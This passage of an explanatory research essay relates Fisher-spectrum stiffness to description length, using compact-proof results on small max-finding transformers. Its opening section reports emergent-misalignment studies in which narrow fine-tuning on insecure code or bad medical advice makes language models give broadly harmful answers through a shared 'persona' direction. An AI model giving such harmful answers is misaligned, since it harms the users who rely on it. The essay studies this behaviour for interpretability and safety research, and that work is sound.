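| Rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights | About 0.3% |

They suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing "persona" direction in the network's internal signals that is associated with harmful answers in general. With more capacity, training can produce a narrower solution. To test whether the direction helps cause harmful answers, they added it to the signals of another model that shared only the first model's original training. This raised the rate of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

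The evidence is limited to one model family, and some results come from a single training run. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no peak at low rank. Training on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers even when all weights were trainable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports disagreement about why narrow data has such broad effects.

The rank-one adapter is compact only relative to the rest of the network, because reproducing the new behaviour also requires the original model's billions of weights. The adapter doesn't explain how those weights turn one extra pattern into a wide range of harmful answers.

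Low rank is also different from stiffness. An adapter can move far along a sloppy direction, or along one that is stiff only on inputs that bring out the persona. Drake and Eberstadt measured how far the network's internal signals moved towards the persona, which does not give the curvature of the loss along the adapter's direction.

### Comparing stiffness with description length

Testing the proposal requires two separate measurements for each behaviour, its own Fisher spectrum and the length of its shortest known description. To obtain the first, researchers can compute Fₖ from examples of that behaviour alone and vary the number of distinct examples. An effective number of stiff directions is

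(sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

This equals 5 for five equal eigenvalues, and is close to 1 when one eigenvalue dominates. In the worked example, a sample divided equally among several facts gives these values:

| Facts in the sample | Effective number of directions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 927 |

For a behaviour that uses only the shared direction, the number of directions stays at 1 however many examples the sample contains. Because the researchers decide how often each example appears, this comparison removes the effect of frequency on the average, but not the effect of practice during training. The network should also be equally confident on the behaviours being compared, since high confidence shrinks the eigenvalues. For arithmetic, the number should level off after a few examples if the network uses a single rotation, but keep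 growing if it uses a large bag of heuristics, because new kinds of problem bring in new rules.

Description length must be measured independently of the spectrum. This rules out the rounding test from the compressibility experiments on the Pythia models, because curvature helps determine how coarsely one can round the weights. Circuit size is an alternative. For example, the bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B has 26 components. However, each component contains so many weights that the count is only a rough guide to length.

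Compact proofs are a more exact measure. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this method scores an explanation on both accuracy and simplicity, because a good explanation allows a short proof with a tight bound.

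Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward blocks, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies the numbers it attends to. The matrix that sets the attention scores is almost exactly rank one, with its largest singular value about 620 times the second.

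| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is even shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker because small parts of the network remain unexplained. A proof has to allow for the worst way these parts could combine, even if they do almost no harm in practice. With one cruder method of bounding them, the guarantee fell to about 0.0003%, although the models were 99.9% accurate. This problem grows with the number of components, so the method is far from practical for a large language model.

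Researchers could test whether stiff directions explain compactness by training the same small network architecture on a rule and on a random table, with equally frequent inputs, and comparing the spectra with the shortest proofs at a given accuracy. The table should need a longer proof whatever the geometry, so this comparison alone would not settle the question. A stronger test would compare networks that had learned the same rule equally well but had different numbers of stiff directions. If those with fewer stiff directions also had shorter proofs, the geometry would explain a difference in proof length that the task does not.
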